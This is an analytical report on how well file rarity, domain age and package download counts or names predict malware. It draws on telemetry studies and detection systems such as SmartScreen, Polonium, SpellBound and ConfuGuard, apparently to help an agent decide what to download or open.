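| Source | What it counts | Harmful before the signal | Signal | Likelihood ratio | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
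| Li and colleagues | Distinct program files | 1.3% | Found on one machine | About 1 | 1.2% |
| Li and colleagues | Singletons | 1.2% | Flagged by the classifier | 66 | 45% |
| Microsoft | Program downloads | 7% | No established reputation | 4 to 30 | 25% to 70% |

Part of the gap comes from counting downloads. A program that a million people download counts a million times, while the Norton figures count it once. Files that a machine compiles for itself never appear among downloads, which removes the largest source of harmless singletons. The base rate of malware was also higher, because attackers often tricked people into downloading it. With a base rate of 1 in 14, a signal that carried no information would have a precision of 7%. The remaining difference, from 7% to between 25% and 70%, is due to the warning itself.

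The warning was better than a plain rarity check because it took the publisher into account. If an established publisher signed a new program, the program inherited the publisher's reputation and triggered no warning. A Chrome update would therefore have passed, even though its files were new. Unsigned programs caused 96% of the warnings, and the rest came from programs whose signing certificates were new or had a history of malware. New publishers, including legitimate ones, had to build up a reputation first.

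Microsoft also reports that 90% of downloads no longer showed any warning. If the other 10% all showed this one, we can estimate its recall and false-positive rate. Out of 1,000 downloads, about 71 would be malware and 100 would trigger the warning. At 25% precision, the warning would catch 25 of the 71 malicious downloads and flag 75 harmless ones, about 8% of all harmless downloads. At 70% precision, it would catch 70 and flag 30 harmless ones. The estimate is rough because some of the 10% may have been blocks for sites already known to be malicious.

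The warning was most useful in the first hours of an attack. In one attack with hundreds of thousands of downloads, it appeared from the start, while antivirus products and lists of bad addresses took more than 11 hours to identify the threat. By then the attack was largely over. Of the Internet Explorer 9 users who clicked to download the program, 99% deleted it or did not run it after seeing the warning. Microsoft was promoting its own product and presumably chose a favourable example, but the case shows that a file's lack of reputation can be informative before anyone has examined it.

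An agent that downloads a ready-made program from a website is more like these users than like the Norton machines. But the 1 in 14 figure is probably too high a base rate for an agent fetching a developer tool, because those users were often responding to fake security alerts or offers of free films.

### What newer telemetry adds

More recent data mostly cover malware, without the harmless files needed for comparison. Kaspersky's *The number of the year* reports that the company detected half a million malicious files a day in 2025, but that figure can't be used to estimate how often a rare file is malicious.

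The number of distinct malicious files is also a poor guide to the number of attacks. WatchGuard's *H2 2025 Internet Security Report* (2026) found that detections of new, unique malware on customers' computers rose by 1,548% in the last quarter of 2025, while total malware detections on those computers fell substantially. Attackers can produce many more unique files without attacking more people, so the singleton share of malware may change quickly.

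*A Deep Dive into VirusTotal* (van Liebergen, Caballero and colleagues, 2022) provides the best newer comparison, using telemetry from tens of millions of Windows devices belonging to a large security company's customers. In one month at the end of 2021, the devices reported 686.5 million distinct files, and the company's antivirus software raised alerts for 1.9 million of them, or about 0.3%. This is lower than the 1.3% implied by the Norton data, but it counts only files that the software caught that month, so it does not show that malware had become rarer.

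The researchers compared these devices with VirusTotal, a website that uses up to 70 antivirus products to scan files people submit. VirusTotal received 39.8 million distinct files in the same month, and at least four products flagged 14.8 million of them, or 37%. People tend to submit files they already find suspicious. A signal with a likelihood ratio of 10 in both places would have a precision of about 86% on VirusTotal's files and 3% on the customers' devices. Researchers often get their malware samples from VirusTotal, so the precision they measure may be far too high for ordinary use.

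VirusTotal also misses many malicious files. The security company detected 11.9 million malicious files that did not appear in VirusTotal's data during the year of the study. Van Liebergen and colleagues looked up a random sample of one million of these, and 89% had never been submitted to VirusTotal. An agent that finds no VirusTotal record for a file's hash has therefore learned little about whether the file is safe.

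Some unwanted software is widespread. Among the files that appeared both on VirusTotal and on customers' devices, one family of unwanted programs had only 198 distinct files but was on 1.1 million devices, so a check for rarity would miss most of it.

The researchers cited the 94% and 80 to 1 figures from Li and colleagues to explain why malware made up so little of the study's telemetry, and did not measure the singleton share again. Those are still the most detailed figures on harmless singletons, but they describe Windows machines of about a decade ago, before coding agents were creating program files.

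### Judging a file by its surroundings

Symantec developed two systems that use more of the telemetry than a simple count does. *Polonium* (Chau, Nachenberg and colleagues, 2011) describes one that judges a file by the machines it appears on. Its premise is that some people are careless about security and collect much more malware than others, so a file found mostly on their machines is suspicious.

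Polonium links 48 million machines to the 903 million files found on them. Each machine has a reputation score based on how its owner uses it. A known good file starts with a 99% probability of being good, a known bad file starts with 1%, and an unknown file starts with a probability that rises with the number of machines that have it. The system then repeatedly updates these estimates along the links, raising a file's probability if it is on reputable machines and lowering a machine's reputation if it has bad files. Polonium detected 87% of malware in the researchers' tests.

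Each link between a file and a machine has only a tiny effect. If a machine is certainly good, the system assigns a probability of 0.501 to a good file being on it and 0.499 to a bad one. One such machine multiplies the odds that a file is good by 0.501 ÷ 0.499, or about 1.004, and a thousand of them multiply the odds by about 55. This can be decisive for a file on a thousand machines, but a singleton, a file found on only one machine, stays close to its initial estimate, which was based on its low prevalence. About 850 million of the 903 million files, or 94%, were singletons.

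The second system, Aesop, rates a file by the other files found on the same machines. *Guilt by Association* (Tamersoy, Roundy and Chau, 2014) defines the similarity of two files as the number of machines that have both, divided by the number that have at least one. If one file is on 8 machines, another is on 9, and 7 machines have both, then 10 machines have at least one and the similarity is 0.7. Aesop groups files with a similarity above 0.5, and an unknown file becomes suspect if it keeps appearing with known malware.

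This measure doesn't work for singletons, because any two on the same machine have a similarity of 1, the highest possible, even if they are unrelated. Aesop avoids these accidental matches by discarding every file found on four or fewer machines.

Aesop was very accurate on the files it could classify. The researchers tested it on files that Symantec had not yet labelled but did label within the next three months. It detected 99.6% of the malicious ones with a false-positive rate of 0.01%, and it identified 79% of them at least a week before Symantec's existing technology. But the test included only 774 malicious files, and Aesop could classify only a small part of the data. Even after it had discarded the rarest files, 40.6 million of the remaining 43.4 million had no useful link to a file with a known label, which left 2.8 million, or about 6%, that it could classify.

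Later systems extend the same approach to more kinds of evidence. *Web Scale Graph Mining for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2024) describes TITAN, a Microsoft system that spreads reputation scores across millions of connected items, incidents and organisations. It too needs a link between an unknown item and a known one.

None of these systems can determine much about a file when it first appears, because they need context from later sightings. With widespread malware, the first few victims are harmed before that context is available. But most malicious files never reach a second machine, so a system has to judge them by what is available at once, such as their contents, their publisher or the site they came from.

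## How well does a domain's age predict harm?

An agent can check a domain's age before it loads a page. A domain's newness is a better sign of harm than a program file's rarity, but it is still a weak one. In data from 2026, blocking every domain less than a week old would catch about a quarter of malicious domains, but it would also block four to nine harmless domains for each malicious one. It would miss harmful pages on old domains, which account for most phishing under some country-code endings.

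### How many malicious domains are new

Mashood and Nabeel (2026), in *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains*, collected 1.52 million domains that VirusTotal first saw between January and May 2026 and that at least five of its scanners flagged. They estimated that attackers had created 89.3% of these domains. The other 10.7% were compromised domains, which means that a legitimate owner had registered the domain and an attacker later broke into the site. For 1.16 million of the attacker-created domains, they could calculate the age on the day VirusTotal first saw the domain. Their results show what share a block would catch:

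| Block domains younger than | Attacker-created domains caught | All malicious domains caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 7.4% | 7% |
| 7 days | 29.9% | 27% |
| 60 days | 50% | 45% |
| 403 days | 90% | 80% |

The last column assumes that the block misses every compromised domain. A 30-day block, a common choice, falls between the second and third rows, so it would miss more than half of the attacker-created domains.

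An attack may begin before anyone submits the domain to VirusTotal, in which case the domain was younger during the attack than these figures imply, and a block would have worked better. The delay before detection also varies between detectors. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (Lim, Mok and colleagues, 2025) studied 690,502 phishing domains from 2021 to 2024. For those that attackers had registered, the median time from registration to detection was 16.3 days, so a 30-day block would catch more than half of them. On one small blocklist, however, the average delay was 388.5 days.

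The finding that 90% of attacker-created domains were younger than 403 days is partly a product of how the study classified domains. Mashood and Nabeel could not investigate 1.5 million sites individually, so they classed a domain as compromised if it was at least three years old or ranked among the 500,000 most popular. This rule keeps almost all domains more than three years old out of the attacker-created group. It would count an attacker's own four-year-old domain as a hacked site, and would usually count a hacked two-year-old legitimate site as attacker-created. The 27% figure for a 7-day block is more reliable because it covers all malicious domains, regardless of how they were classed.

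### What happens in the first hours of use

In *The modality of mortality in domain names*, Foremski and Vixie (2018) instead measured a domain's age from the first time a worldwide network of sensors saw somebody look it up. They followed 23.8 million domains for a week each from that point, and called a domain dead once a blocklist included it or a registrar (a company that sells domains), registry or hosting provider removed it. By the end of the week 9.3% were dead, and half of those had died within 4 hours and 16 minutes. Blocklists caused most of the deaths, usually in under an hour. Registry removals took a median of 76 hours.

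The median of four hours doesn't contradict the median of 60 days in the 2026 data. Foremski and Vixie started counting at a domain's first use, which can come months after registration. They also stopped after a week and counted a domain that a blocklist added on the eighth day as a survivor, so four hours is typical only of domains that die quickly.

These results support a short delay after first use. About 63% of the deaths came within 24 hours, so a person who waited a day and then checked the blocklists would avoid many of these domains. Foremski and Vixie recommend blocking new domains for anywhere from a few hours to a week. The registration record does not include the date of first use, so an agent would have to get it from a company with its own sensors, such as Farsight Security, where both researchers worked.

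### How many new domains are malicious

According to Interisle's *Malicious Registrations in the Domain Name Market* (2026), customers registered nearly 85 million domains with generic endings, such as .com and .top, in 2025. By mid-May 2026, 8.5 million of them, or 10%, had appeared on blocklists.

Interisle, a consulting firm, thinks the true share may be about 20%. It expects blocklists to add more of these domains during 2026, which would bring the total to 10.1 million. It then adds two unlisted domains for every three listed ones, which raises the total to 16.8 million. It uses that ratio because ICANN researchers found roughly that many unlisted domains when they searched for others from the same bulk purchases.

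The first step looks reasonable. Blocklists already include 723,000 (12%) of the 5.9 million domains from January 2025, which have had the longest time to be noticed. The second step is more speculative, but blocklists miss many malicious domains. For example, the FBI published a list of more than 332,000 domains linked to FUNNULL, a company that supplies infrastructure to online fraudsters. Only 56.6% of them appeared on the blocklists that Interisle follows.

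If 10% of new domains are malicious, a rule that blocks every new domain blocks nine harmless ones for each malicious one. If 20% are malicious, it blocks four harmless ones for each. The ratios are the same whether the block lasts 7 days or 30, because every domain goes through its first week. A longer block catches more attacks but also keeps harmless domains blocked for longer.

Blocking a malicious domain for a week helps only if someone would have used it in an attack that week. Suppose 30% of malicious domains become active that early, in line with Mashood and Nabeel's data. Of every 100 new domains, a 7-day block would then stop 3 to 6 that attackers were about to use and 80 to 90 harmless ones, which is between 13 and 30 harmless domains for each useful block.

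We can also estimate a likelihood ratio for newness, using a base rate for domains of all ages. *Not What It Used To Be*, a 2026 workshop paper by Szurdi, Ramesh and colleagues, classified 343 million registered domains with data from Palo Alto Networks, which blocks more than 16 million registered domains. The base rate is therefore about 4.7%, or odds of about 1 to 20. For domains registered in the past year or so, Interisle's figures give odds of between 1 to 9 and 1 to 4. This makes the likelihood ratio between about 2 and 5, at the low end of the range for Microsoft's SmartScreen warning. It may be lower, because Interisle counts every domain that was ever listed, while the 343 million exclude malicious domains that have already been deleted.

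Some of the link between age and harm comes from how people measure harm. Interisle notes that blocklists' scoring systems rate young domains as less trustworthy, so a new domain is more likely to be listed than an old one that behaves the same way. Studies that test age against blocklists will therefore tend to overstate how well it predicts harm.

### Why one company reported 70%

Unit 42 reported a much higher figure. It examined new domains between March and May 2019 and found that more than 70% were "malicious", "suspicious" or "not safe for work". It recommended blocking every domain that had been registered or had changed owner in the past 32 days.

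Only 1.27% of the new domains were malicious, meaning that they spread malware, controlled infected machines or were used for phishing. The "suspicious" group included parked domains, which show a placeholder or advertisements, and sites with too little content to classify. Many legitimate sites look like this in their first weeks because the owner buys the name before building the site. The "not safe for work" group included adult and gambling sites, which a company may want to block for other reasons.

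With the narrow definition, Unit 42's rule would block 78 other domains for each malicious one. Unit 42 argues for blocking them anyway because many malicious domains last only hours or days and may disappear before any security company detects them. If so, the true figure is higher than 1.27%, but still far below 70%.

Other estimates fall between these two figures. Interisle cites the security company Infoblox, which classed 25.1% of the domains it first observed in 2025 as malicious or suspicious.

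| Source | Which domains count as new | What counts as bad | Share | Other domains blocked per bad one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42 | Registered or changed owner within 32 days | Malware, control of infected machines, phishing | 1.27% | 78 |
| Foremski and Vixie | First used within the past week | Blocklisted or removed | 9.3% | 10 |
| Interisle | Registered in 2025, generic endings | Blocklisted by May 2026 | 10% | 9 |
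| Interisle | The same | Projected malicious registrations | 20% | 4 |
| Infoblox | First observed in 2025 | Malicious or suspicious | 25.1% | 3 |
| Unit 42 | Registered or changed owner within 32 days | Also parked, near-empty, adult and gambling sites | Over 70% | Under 0.5 |

The choice of blocklists matters about as much as the definition. Interisle's eight sources listed 14.9 million domains in 2025, while the four used by the NetBeacon Institute, which tracks only phishing and malware, listed 375,311. Two of the blocklist companies that Interisle relies on, Spamhaus and SURBL, also sponsor it, though Interisle says sponsors did not influence the findings.

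Christian Dawson, who heads an association of internet infrastructure companies, argues in CircleID's *What the Interisle Report Reveals, and What It Doesn’t, About DNS Abuse* that a blocklist entry is not enough evidence to take a domain away from its owner. Suspending a domain shuts down every site and mailbox on it and is hard to undo. But he accepts that blocklists work well for quick, reversible decisions, such as whether an email filter should let a message through. An agent's decision whether to open a page is similarly quick and reversible, so his objection has less force here.

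### Registrations are different from visits

Like the Norton figures for files, these shares count each domain once, however many people visit it. Blocking a harmless domain that no one visits affects no one. The precision a user experiences depends on how often they try to open new domains of each kind.

If an age rule blocks 100 new domains and 10 of them are malicious, the share of blocked visits that are to malicious domains depends on how often the agent tries to open each one. An agent that follows links from technical documentation might try each harmless domain five times as often as each malicious one. It would then make 450 visits to harmless domains for every 10 to malicious ones, so only 2% of its blocked visits would be to malicious domains. An agent that reads incoming email might do the opposite, because phishers send out links in bulk. If it tried each malicious domain five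 times as often as each harmless one, 36% of its blocked visits would be to malicious domains.

Real traffic is far more uneven than this. Mashood and Nabeel counted the lookups that sensors had recorded for each attacker-created domain. The median was 493, but the top 1% had more than about 91,600 each and the highest count exceeded 2.1 billion. A block that caught 30% of the domains could therefore prevent much more or much less than 30% of the harm. They did not publish matching counts for harmless new domains, which are needed to calculate precision per visit.

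### What the ending and the seller add

The risk of a new domain varies greatly with its ending, or top-level domain. Interisle found that 4.9% of the .com domains registered in 2025 were malicious, compared with 34.6% for .top and 72.9% for .locker. Blocking new .com domains would stop about 19 harmless ones for each malicious one, while blocking new .top domains would stop about 2.

A domain's registrar can be even more informative than its age. At GoDaddy, the largest registrar, 4.7% of new domains were malicious, compared with 87.6% at NICENIC, a smaller one. Compared with the average new domain, a registration at NICENIC has a likelihood ratio of over 60, far higher than the ratio for newness itself. The record that gives a domain's creation date also lists its registrar, so an agent that has looked up the age already has this information.

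Szurdi and colleagues compared endings by when they became available. Their malicious category is fairly broad and includes scams and adware.

| Type of ending | Malicious, June 2021 | Malicious, September 2025 | Average of cheapest prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older generic endings, such as .com | 1.4% | 3.8% | $7.76 |
| First wave, from 2013 | 1.6% | 11.6% | $2.91 |
| Second wave, from about 2016 | 2.4% | 14.5% | $2.55 |
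| Third wave, from about 2021 | 1.1% | 23.8% | $1.79 |
| Country endings | 1.2% | 2.8% | $10.42 |

The newest endings were the worst in 2025, but four years earlier they had the lowest malicious share in the table, so a list of risky endings can become outdated quickly. Within the first wave, older endings tended to have a somewhat higher malicious share (a correlation of 0.37), so endings do not become safer simply by getting older.

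Popular endings, meaning those with many registrations, were also worse. Among the newer generic endings, the average malicious share was 4.1% for those with fewer than 100,000 domains and 10.1% for those with more than a million. Criminals who buy in bulk add to the number of registrations, so a high number doesn't show that ordinary people trust an ending. For example, .bond had 1.09 million malicious domains in September 2025.

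Low prices probably attract criminals, but researchers disagree about how strongly. *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025), a study for ICANN, estimated that each dollar off the registration fee is associated with 49% more malicious domains. Szurdi and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.24 between a domain ending's lowest price and the share of its domains that are malicious, so price accounts for about 6% of the variation. They suggest that so many endings are now cheap that criminals choose between them for other reasons, such as weak identity checks or easy bulk buying. *INFERMAL* also found that registrars that let customers register domains or open accounts through a programming interface had about five times as many malicious domains.

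### What popularity lists add to age

Researchers often use Tranco, a public ranking of the million most popular domains. Only 4,422 of the 1.52 million malicious domains in Mashood and Nabeel's data, or 0.3%, ranked in Tranco's top 500,000. An age rule that exempted the top 500,000 would miss almost no additional malicious domains, and it would no longer block new sites that had quickly become popular.

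The list is much less useful for deciding what to block. Of the roughly 343 million registered domains, more than 99.8% of the harmless ones are also outside the top 500,000, so absence from the list has a likelihood ratio of about 1, just as being a singleton did for program files. A small library's documentation site may be ten years old and never appear on the list. Age is more useful here because it can distinguish that site from a domain registered yesterday.

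The 0.3% may also be too low. The study covers only domains that first appeared in VirusTotal in 2026, and most popular sites probably appeared there years earlier. If somebody hacked one of those sites in 2026, the study would have left it out.

### Harmful pages on old domains

An attacker who breaks into an old website can put a phishing page on it without registering a new domain, and the old domain will pass any age check. Estimates of how common this is vary widely. Mashood and Nabeel classed 10.7% of their malicious domains as compromised, but that figure is probably too low because of the domains their study left out. Lim and colleagues put the share among phishing domains at 33.9%. Afnic's *Study highlights characteristics of compromised and maliciously registered domain names* summarises an older study in which about a quarter of phishing domains were compromised.

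*Characterizing and Mitigating Phishing Attacks at ccTLD Scale* (Moura, Daniels and colleagues, 2024) reports the highest share of compromised domains. It covers 28,754 phishing domains under the Dutch, Irish and Belgian country endings over up to ten years. About 80% were compromised, so blocking new domains, even for a long time after registration, would have caught only about a fifth. Attackers who imitated a national company, such as a local bank, often registered a new domain under that country's ending, while those who imitated international companies mostly used old sites that they had hacked.

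Registration rules help explain why new domains played such a small part. Ireland's registry accepts only people and businesses with a connection to the country, which almost eliminated phishing on newly registered domains but did not stop attackers from hacking existing ones. Belgium's registry used to flag about 30% of new registrations for an identity check and kept those domains offline until the owner passed it. Where a registry has already stopped most malicious registrations, also checking a domain's age catches few additional ones.

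Compromised domains are usually too old for a practical block on new domains to catch. In the study that Afnic summarises, about 57% of them were at least six years old when a blocklist listed the harmful page, while 84% of the domains registered by attackers were less than a year old. Lim and colleagues, however, report a median age of only 86 days for compromised domains. Their method may have misclassified many attacker-registered domains as compromised, because few legitimate sites are hacked within three months of registration.

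Shared hosting causes a similar problem without any hacking. Services such as blogspot.com let anyone create a site under the service's own domain, so a phishing page at an address like usps-tracking-service.blogspot.com appears to be as old and popular as Blogspot. The studies don't show how common this is, because Interisle counts such a service as one domain however many harmful sites it hosts, and Lim and colleagues removed these services from their data. An agent therefore needs to recognise shared services and not treat a service's age as evidence about an individual site.

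One alternative is to check when the full host name, including the part before the service's domain, first came into use. But in early 2018, Farsight's sensors detected more than 150 new host names every second, compared with about two new domains, so a rule that flagged every new host name would raise roughly 75 times as many alerts as one that flagged every new domain.

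## Are new or rarely downloaded packages more often malicious?

New packages are probably more likely to be malicious than packages in general, but rarely downloaded ones are barely more likely to be. On PyPI, about 1% of new packages seem to be malicious, roughly ten times the share among all uploads. Almost every package has a low download count, so a low count alone is little reason for suspicion. It is more useful when the package's name resembles that of a popular one, because the less downloaded of the two is probably the imitation.

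### Almost every package has few downloads

*SpellBound* (Taylor, Vaidya and colleagues, 2020) analysed a snapshot of npm and PyPI from February 2020. It counted a package as popular if it had at least 350 downloads a week, because npm's creators had estimated that a package can get up to 50 downloads a day without any developer installing it. Of the 1.22 million npm packages, 93.9% fell below that level, as did 93.3% of the 221,000 packages on PyPI. Most packages had no more than ten downloads a week, while 0.6% of npm packages had more than 100,000.

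A rule that flags every npm package with fewer than 350 weekly downloads would therefore flag about 94% of harmless packages. Even if every malicious package were also below 350, the likelihood ratio would be only 100 ÷ 93.9, or about 1.07. Program files have the same problem, since nearly all harmless files were singletons too.

Rarely downloaded packages make up a much smaller share of downloads than of packages. The 1.15 million npm packages with fewer than 350 weekly downloads account for at most 2.2% of the registry's 17.9 billion weekly downloads, and bots produce much of that. On PyPI the maximum is 7.2%. An agent that installs packages in the same proportions as everyone else would rarely encounter these packages, so flagging them would cause few false alarms. But this check would miss malicious releases of popular packages, such as the compromised version of axios.

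Low download counts are especially unusual among the dependencies of popular packages, because installing a popular package usually downloads its dependencies too. A rarely downloaded dependency of a popular package, like plain-crypto-js in the axios attack, deserves more suspicion than a rare package that a user asked for by name. A maintainer who moves code into a new package creates the same pattern, so it doesn't prove an attack.

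### How many new packages are malicious

*One Detector Fits All* provides the best available base rate. Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues ran a malware detector on 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days. On an average day, it found 2.48 malicious packages and raised 2.18 false alarms. In total, it found about 92 malicious packages, or 1 in 1,000. The detector's false-positive rate was about 0.09%, and at this base rate just over half of its alerts were correct.

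Many of the 91,949 must have been updates to existing packages, because the detector scanned almost 2,500 a day while PyPI grew by about 220 packages a day. *ConfuGuard* (Jiang, Çakar and colleagues, 2025) put PyPI at 619,000 packages in January 2025, and the growth rate is measured from the 2020 snapshot to that figure. If all the malicious packages were new, then 2.48 of every 220 new packages were malicious, or 1.1%.

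New packages would then make up all of the malicious uploads but only about 9% of the harmless ones, so newness has a likelihood ratio of about 11. The true ratio is probably lower, because some malicious uploads are new releases of established packages, and because PyPI also deletes packages, which means more than 220 new ones must appear each day. The 1.1% could be too high or too low, because the detector also missed an unknown number of malicious packages.

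If 1.1% of new packages are malicious, blocking every new package would block about 90 harmless ones for each malicious one. New domains are much riskier. Interisle found that 10% of those registered in 2025 were malicious.

A similar estimate for npm is harder because its size is uncertain. Jiang and colleagues counted 5.1 million packages in January 2025, while *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives 3.57 million for July 2025. Some totals may include packages that npm has since removed. The two counts imply that npm has grown by between 1,200 and 2,200 packages a day since 2020.

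### How SpellBound combines downloads with names

Attackers often publish a package whose name is easy to mistake for a trusted one, which researchers call package confusion. Typosquatting is the kind that relies on typing errors. Taylor and colleagues built SpellBound to catch it before the package reaches the user's machine. It works in four steps:

1. When a user asks for a package, the package manager lists everything it depends on and drops whatever is already installed.
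2. SpellBound looks up the weekly downloads of each remaining package and lets through any with at least 15,000.
3. It compares the name of each less popular package with the names of all packages above the threshold.
4. If two names are similar, it shows both with their download counts and asks the user whether to continue. Answering no cancels the whole installation.

Two names count as similar if they differ in one of six ways:

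- a repeated letter (reequest for request)
- a missing letter (comander for commander)
- two letters in the wrong order (axois for axios)
- words in a different order (import-mysql for mysql-import)
- a neighbouring key or a lookalike character (signqle for signale)
- a version number at the end (underscore.string-2 for underscore.string).

The researchers first tried edit distance, the number of single-character changes that turn one name into another. It produced far too many matches, because short names are often similar by chance. There are only 17,576 combinations of three letters, and npm already had 9,371 packages with three-letter names.

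SpellBound's best-known find was loadsh, a package with 2,593 downloads a week. Its name swaps two letters of lodash, which had 27.7 million. The code was an exact copy of lodash 4.17.11 and contained nothing malicious, but nobody had updated it, so its users were missing fixes for a known vulnerability. Sixty-three packages depended on loadsh, many of them for over a year. Taylor and colleagues emailed the maintainers of those packages, and all three who replied had meant to use lodash. npm then took over loadsh and marked it as deprecated.

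By then, neither a 30-day age rule nor a rule that flags packages with fewer than 350 downloads would have flagged loadsh. Agents make few typing errors of their own, but an agent that installed any of the 63 packages would also have installed loadsh because somebody else had mistyped a name.

Lowering the threshold of 15,000 weekly downloads would exempt more successful imitations from the check, but raising it would flag more ordinary packages, because similar names are common on npm even among well-used packages. At 15,000, SpellBound warns about memory-stream, which had 6,047 weekly downloads compared with 1.1 million for memorystream, but not about is-array, which had 69,131 compared with 30 million for isarray.

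### What the warning rate means

With this threshold, SpellBound would warn on about 0.1% of npm downloads and 0.5% of PyPI downloads. These rates include correct warnings, so the 0.5% is not a false-positive rate, though people sometimes quote it as one. Taylor and colleagues did not determine how many warnings were correct. Since nearly all downloads are harmless, the false-positive rate per download can't be much higher than 0.5%, but the share of warnings that are false could still be close to 100%.

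SpellBound's six name rules detected about 60% of the packages that npm's security team had reported as typosquatting. Most of the packages the rules missed had names that the researchers chose not to flag, such as bwffer-xor, which npm counted as an imitation of buffer-xor. The researchers thought that hardly anyone would type such names by accident and that flagging them would cause too many warnings.

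SpellBound flagged 12,073 npm packages directly, about 1% of the registry. Catching 60% of typosquats while flagging 1% of all packages gives a likelihood ratio of about 60, compared with 1.07 for a low download count alone. Most of that improvement comes from the name check. The download count is also essential, because name similarity is the same in both directions and so can't distinguish the imitation, loadsh, from the original, lodash. Without download counts, SpellBound would also warn on every install of lodash. Those installs make up 0.15% of npm downloads, more than all of SpellBound's npm warnings combined.

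### Names that confuse without a typing error

Many misleading names contain no misspelling. Neupane, Holmes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Typosquatting*, sorted more than 1,200 documented attacks into 13 kinds of confusion and found that many depend on a name's meaning. An attacker can replace a word with a related one (bzip for bz2file), use another spelling (colourama for colorama) or reorder the words (nmap-python for python-nmap). Some npm names begin with the owner's name, as in @cicada/render, and an attacker can imitate one by publishing cicada-render.

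Jiang and colleagues added four kinds, partly to cover registries where every name includes an owner. On Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, an attacker can pose as the owner, for example by using facebook-llama instead of meta-llama. An attacker can also change both the owner and the package name. For Go packages, an attacker can register a domain that looks like a trusted mirror. The fourth kind relies on mistyped commands. Someone who types "npm i help" instead of "npm i --help" installs a package called help.

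A detector that covers more kinds of name confusion also raises more false alarms. Neupane and colleagues' detector, Typomind, found 640,482 packages with suspicious names that their security analysis did not identify as malware. Jiang and colleagues examined 601 of these and judged 464 (77%) to be harmless. They believed the other 137 were attacks in preparation that did not yet contain malware.

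Attackers also seem to be moving away from close imitations. Sonatype, a software security company, found that only 9% of malicious packages rely on typosquatting alone, according to Compare the Cloud's *Sonatype research*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Move Past Typosquatting to Realistic Package Impersonation* reports that attackers now favour names with words such as "plugin", "config" and "sdk", which look like ordinary additions to a popular framework. Such names need not closely resemble the name of any single package.

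This greatly weakens a check like SpellBound's. If it catches 60% of typosquats, and typosquats are 9% of malicious packages, it catches about 5% of malicious packages overall. Its likelihood ratio for malware in general would be about 5 rather than 60. The calendar package from the first example could easily have a plausible, original name, and the agent would then have to rely on signals other than name similarity.

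### How ConfuGuard clears harmless packages

ConfuGuard, built by Jiang and colleagues, first searches broadly for similar names, then uses package metadata to discard false alarms. It treats npm, PyPI and RubyGems packages with at least 5,000 weekly downloads as likely targets. Maven (for Java) and Go do not publish download counts, so for those packages it uses a ranking from ecosyste.ms based on signs such as stars and the number of dependents.

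A name is suspicious if it is within two single-character changes of a target's name, or if a language-processing model tuned on about 9 million package names rates the two as very similar. ConfuGuard checks popular packages too, but compares them only with packages that have at least ten times as many downloads. SpellBound ignores any package above its popularity threshold.

ConfuGuard then checks for innocent explanations. The two packages may have clearly different purposes, which ConfuGuard judges by comparing their descriptions. They may share a maintainer, or one may be an open copy of the other with no harmful changes. A difference of more than 30% in the length of the names suggests that they are unrelated. ConfuGuard also checks whether a package has moved to a new name and whether a domain is a genuine mirror.

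The remaining rules concern the suspicious package itself. A licence, contact details, a link to a code repository and a clear description count in its favour, as does a well-known maintainer or an organisation on a trusted list. ConfuGuard uses a language model for rules that require judgement, such as whether a maintainer is well known or a description looks malicious. ConfuGuard then combines the results into a risk score, and human analysts review the alerts. In the researchers' tests, a distinct purpose and signs of malicious intent affected the score most.

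One rule classes a package as actively maintained, and so more likely to be legitimate, if it was updated in the past 30 days or has more than five versions. Read literally, this rule would favour a package that first appeared yesterday. Recent activity is reassuring only if the package also has a long history.

### What ConfuGuard's accuracy figures measure

In the final version of *ConfuGuard*, presented at the software engineering conference ICSE in 2026, the metadata checks cut the false-positive rate from 80% to 28% and added an average of 14 seconds per package. The system covers seven registries, and analysts at the company that uses it have confirmed 630 attacks.

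These rates are probably the share of alerts that were false, not the share of harmless packages that were flagged. An earlier version of the paper gave a starting rate of 77%, which was the 464 harmless packages among the 601 name-only alerts described above. If the final figures use the same definition, precision rose from 20% to 72%, but we can't calculate a likelihood ratio without knowing what share of harmless packages ConfuGuard flags. The rates also depend on whether analysts count a package with a misleading name but no malware as an attack.

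ConfuGuard did much worse in a test reported in *AgentGuard* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026). The test used 2,337 packages that analysts had reviewed while ConfuGuard was being developed and deployed, including 633 confusion attacks. ConfuGuard caught 53% of the attacks and flagged 49% of the harmless packages, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1. The test was unusually hard because most of the harmless packages had already caused false alarms. The results table wrongly lists ConfuGuard's precision as 55%, while the other figures imply about 29%.

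AgentGuard, the researchers' own system, caught 64% of the attacks and flagged 14% of the harmless packages. It compares the suspicious package's size, files, dependencies and code with those of the package it resembles. A small program that steals passwords looks very different from the large library whose name it copies, even if the attacker has also copied the description.

AgentGuard's classifier also uses the package's age, the time since its last release and its number of versions. Li, Ma and colleagues included age because an attacker can't easily forge a creation date. They cite an earlier system, MeMPtec, whose developers simulated attackers altering package metadata. Models that relied on easily changed fields such as descriptions failed badly, while those that also used fields such as age did much better. But age is only one of AgentGuard's 18 inputs, so the overall results don't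 show how much it contributes.

### How much other metadata adds

Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-scale Fine-grained Analysis of Packages in Open-Source Software Ecosystems*, compared about 1,000 malicious packages with 50,000 legitimate ones from npm, PyPI and RubyGems. The malicious packages had much less metadata. About 37% had no description, nearly half listed no author or maintainer, and about 60% had no dependencies. Only 30% included a link to a website or code repository, compared with 91% of the legitimate packages.

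They then trained classifiers on npm package metadata, including names, descriptions and authors but not age or downloads. The best one caught 87.9% of the malicious packages, and 96.4% of the packages it flagged were malicious. These results imply that nearly half of the test packages were malicious and that the classifier flagged about 3% of the harmless ones. If 1 in 1,000 packages were malicious, as in the PyPI scan, only about 3% of the packages it flagged would be malicious.

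Install scripts are another useful signal. Guo and colleagues collected 6,420 malicious npm releases, and 82% of them declared an install script. They cite earlier research that found such scripts in only 2.2% of npm packages.

| Signal | Share of malicious packages | Share of harmless packages | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 350 downloads a week | At most 100% | 94% | At most 1.07 |
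| No link to a website or repository | 70% | 9% | 8 |
| Flagged by the metadata classifier | 88% | 3% | 30 |
| Has an install script | 82% | 2.2% | 37 |

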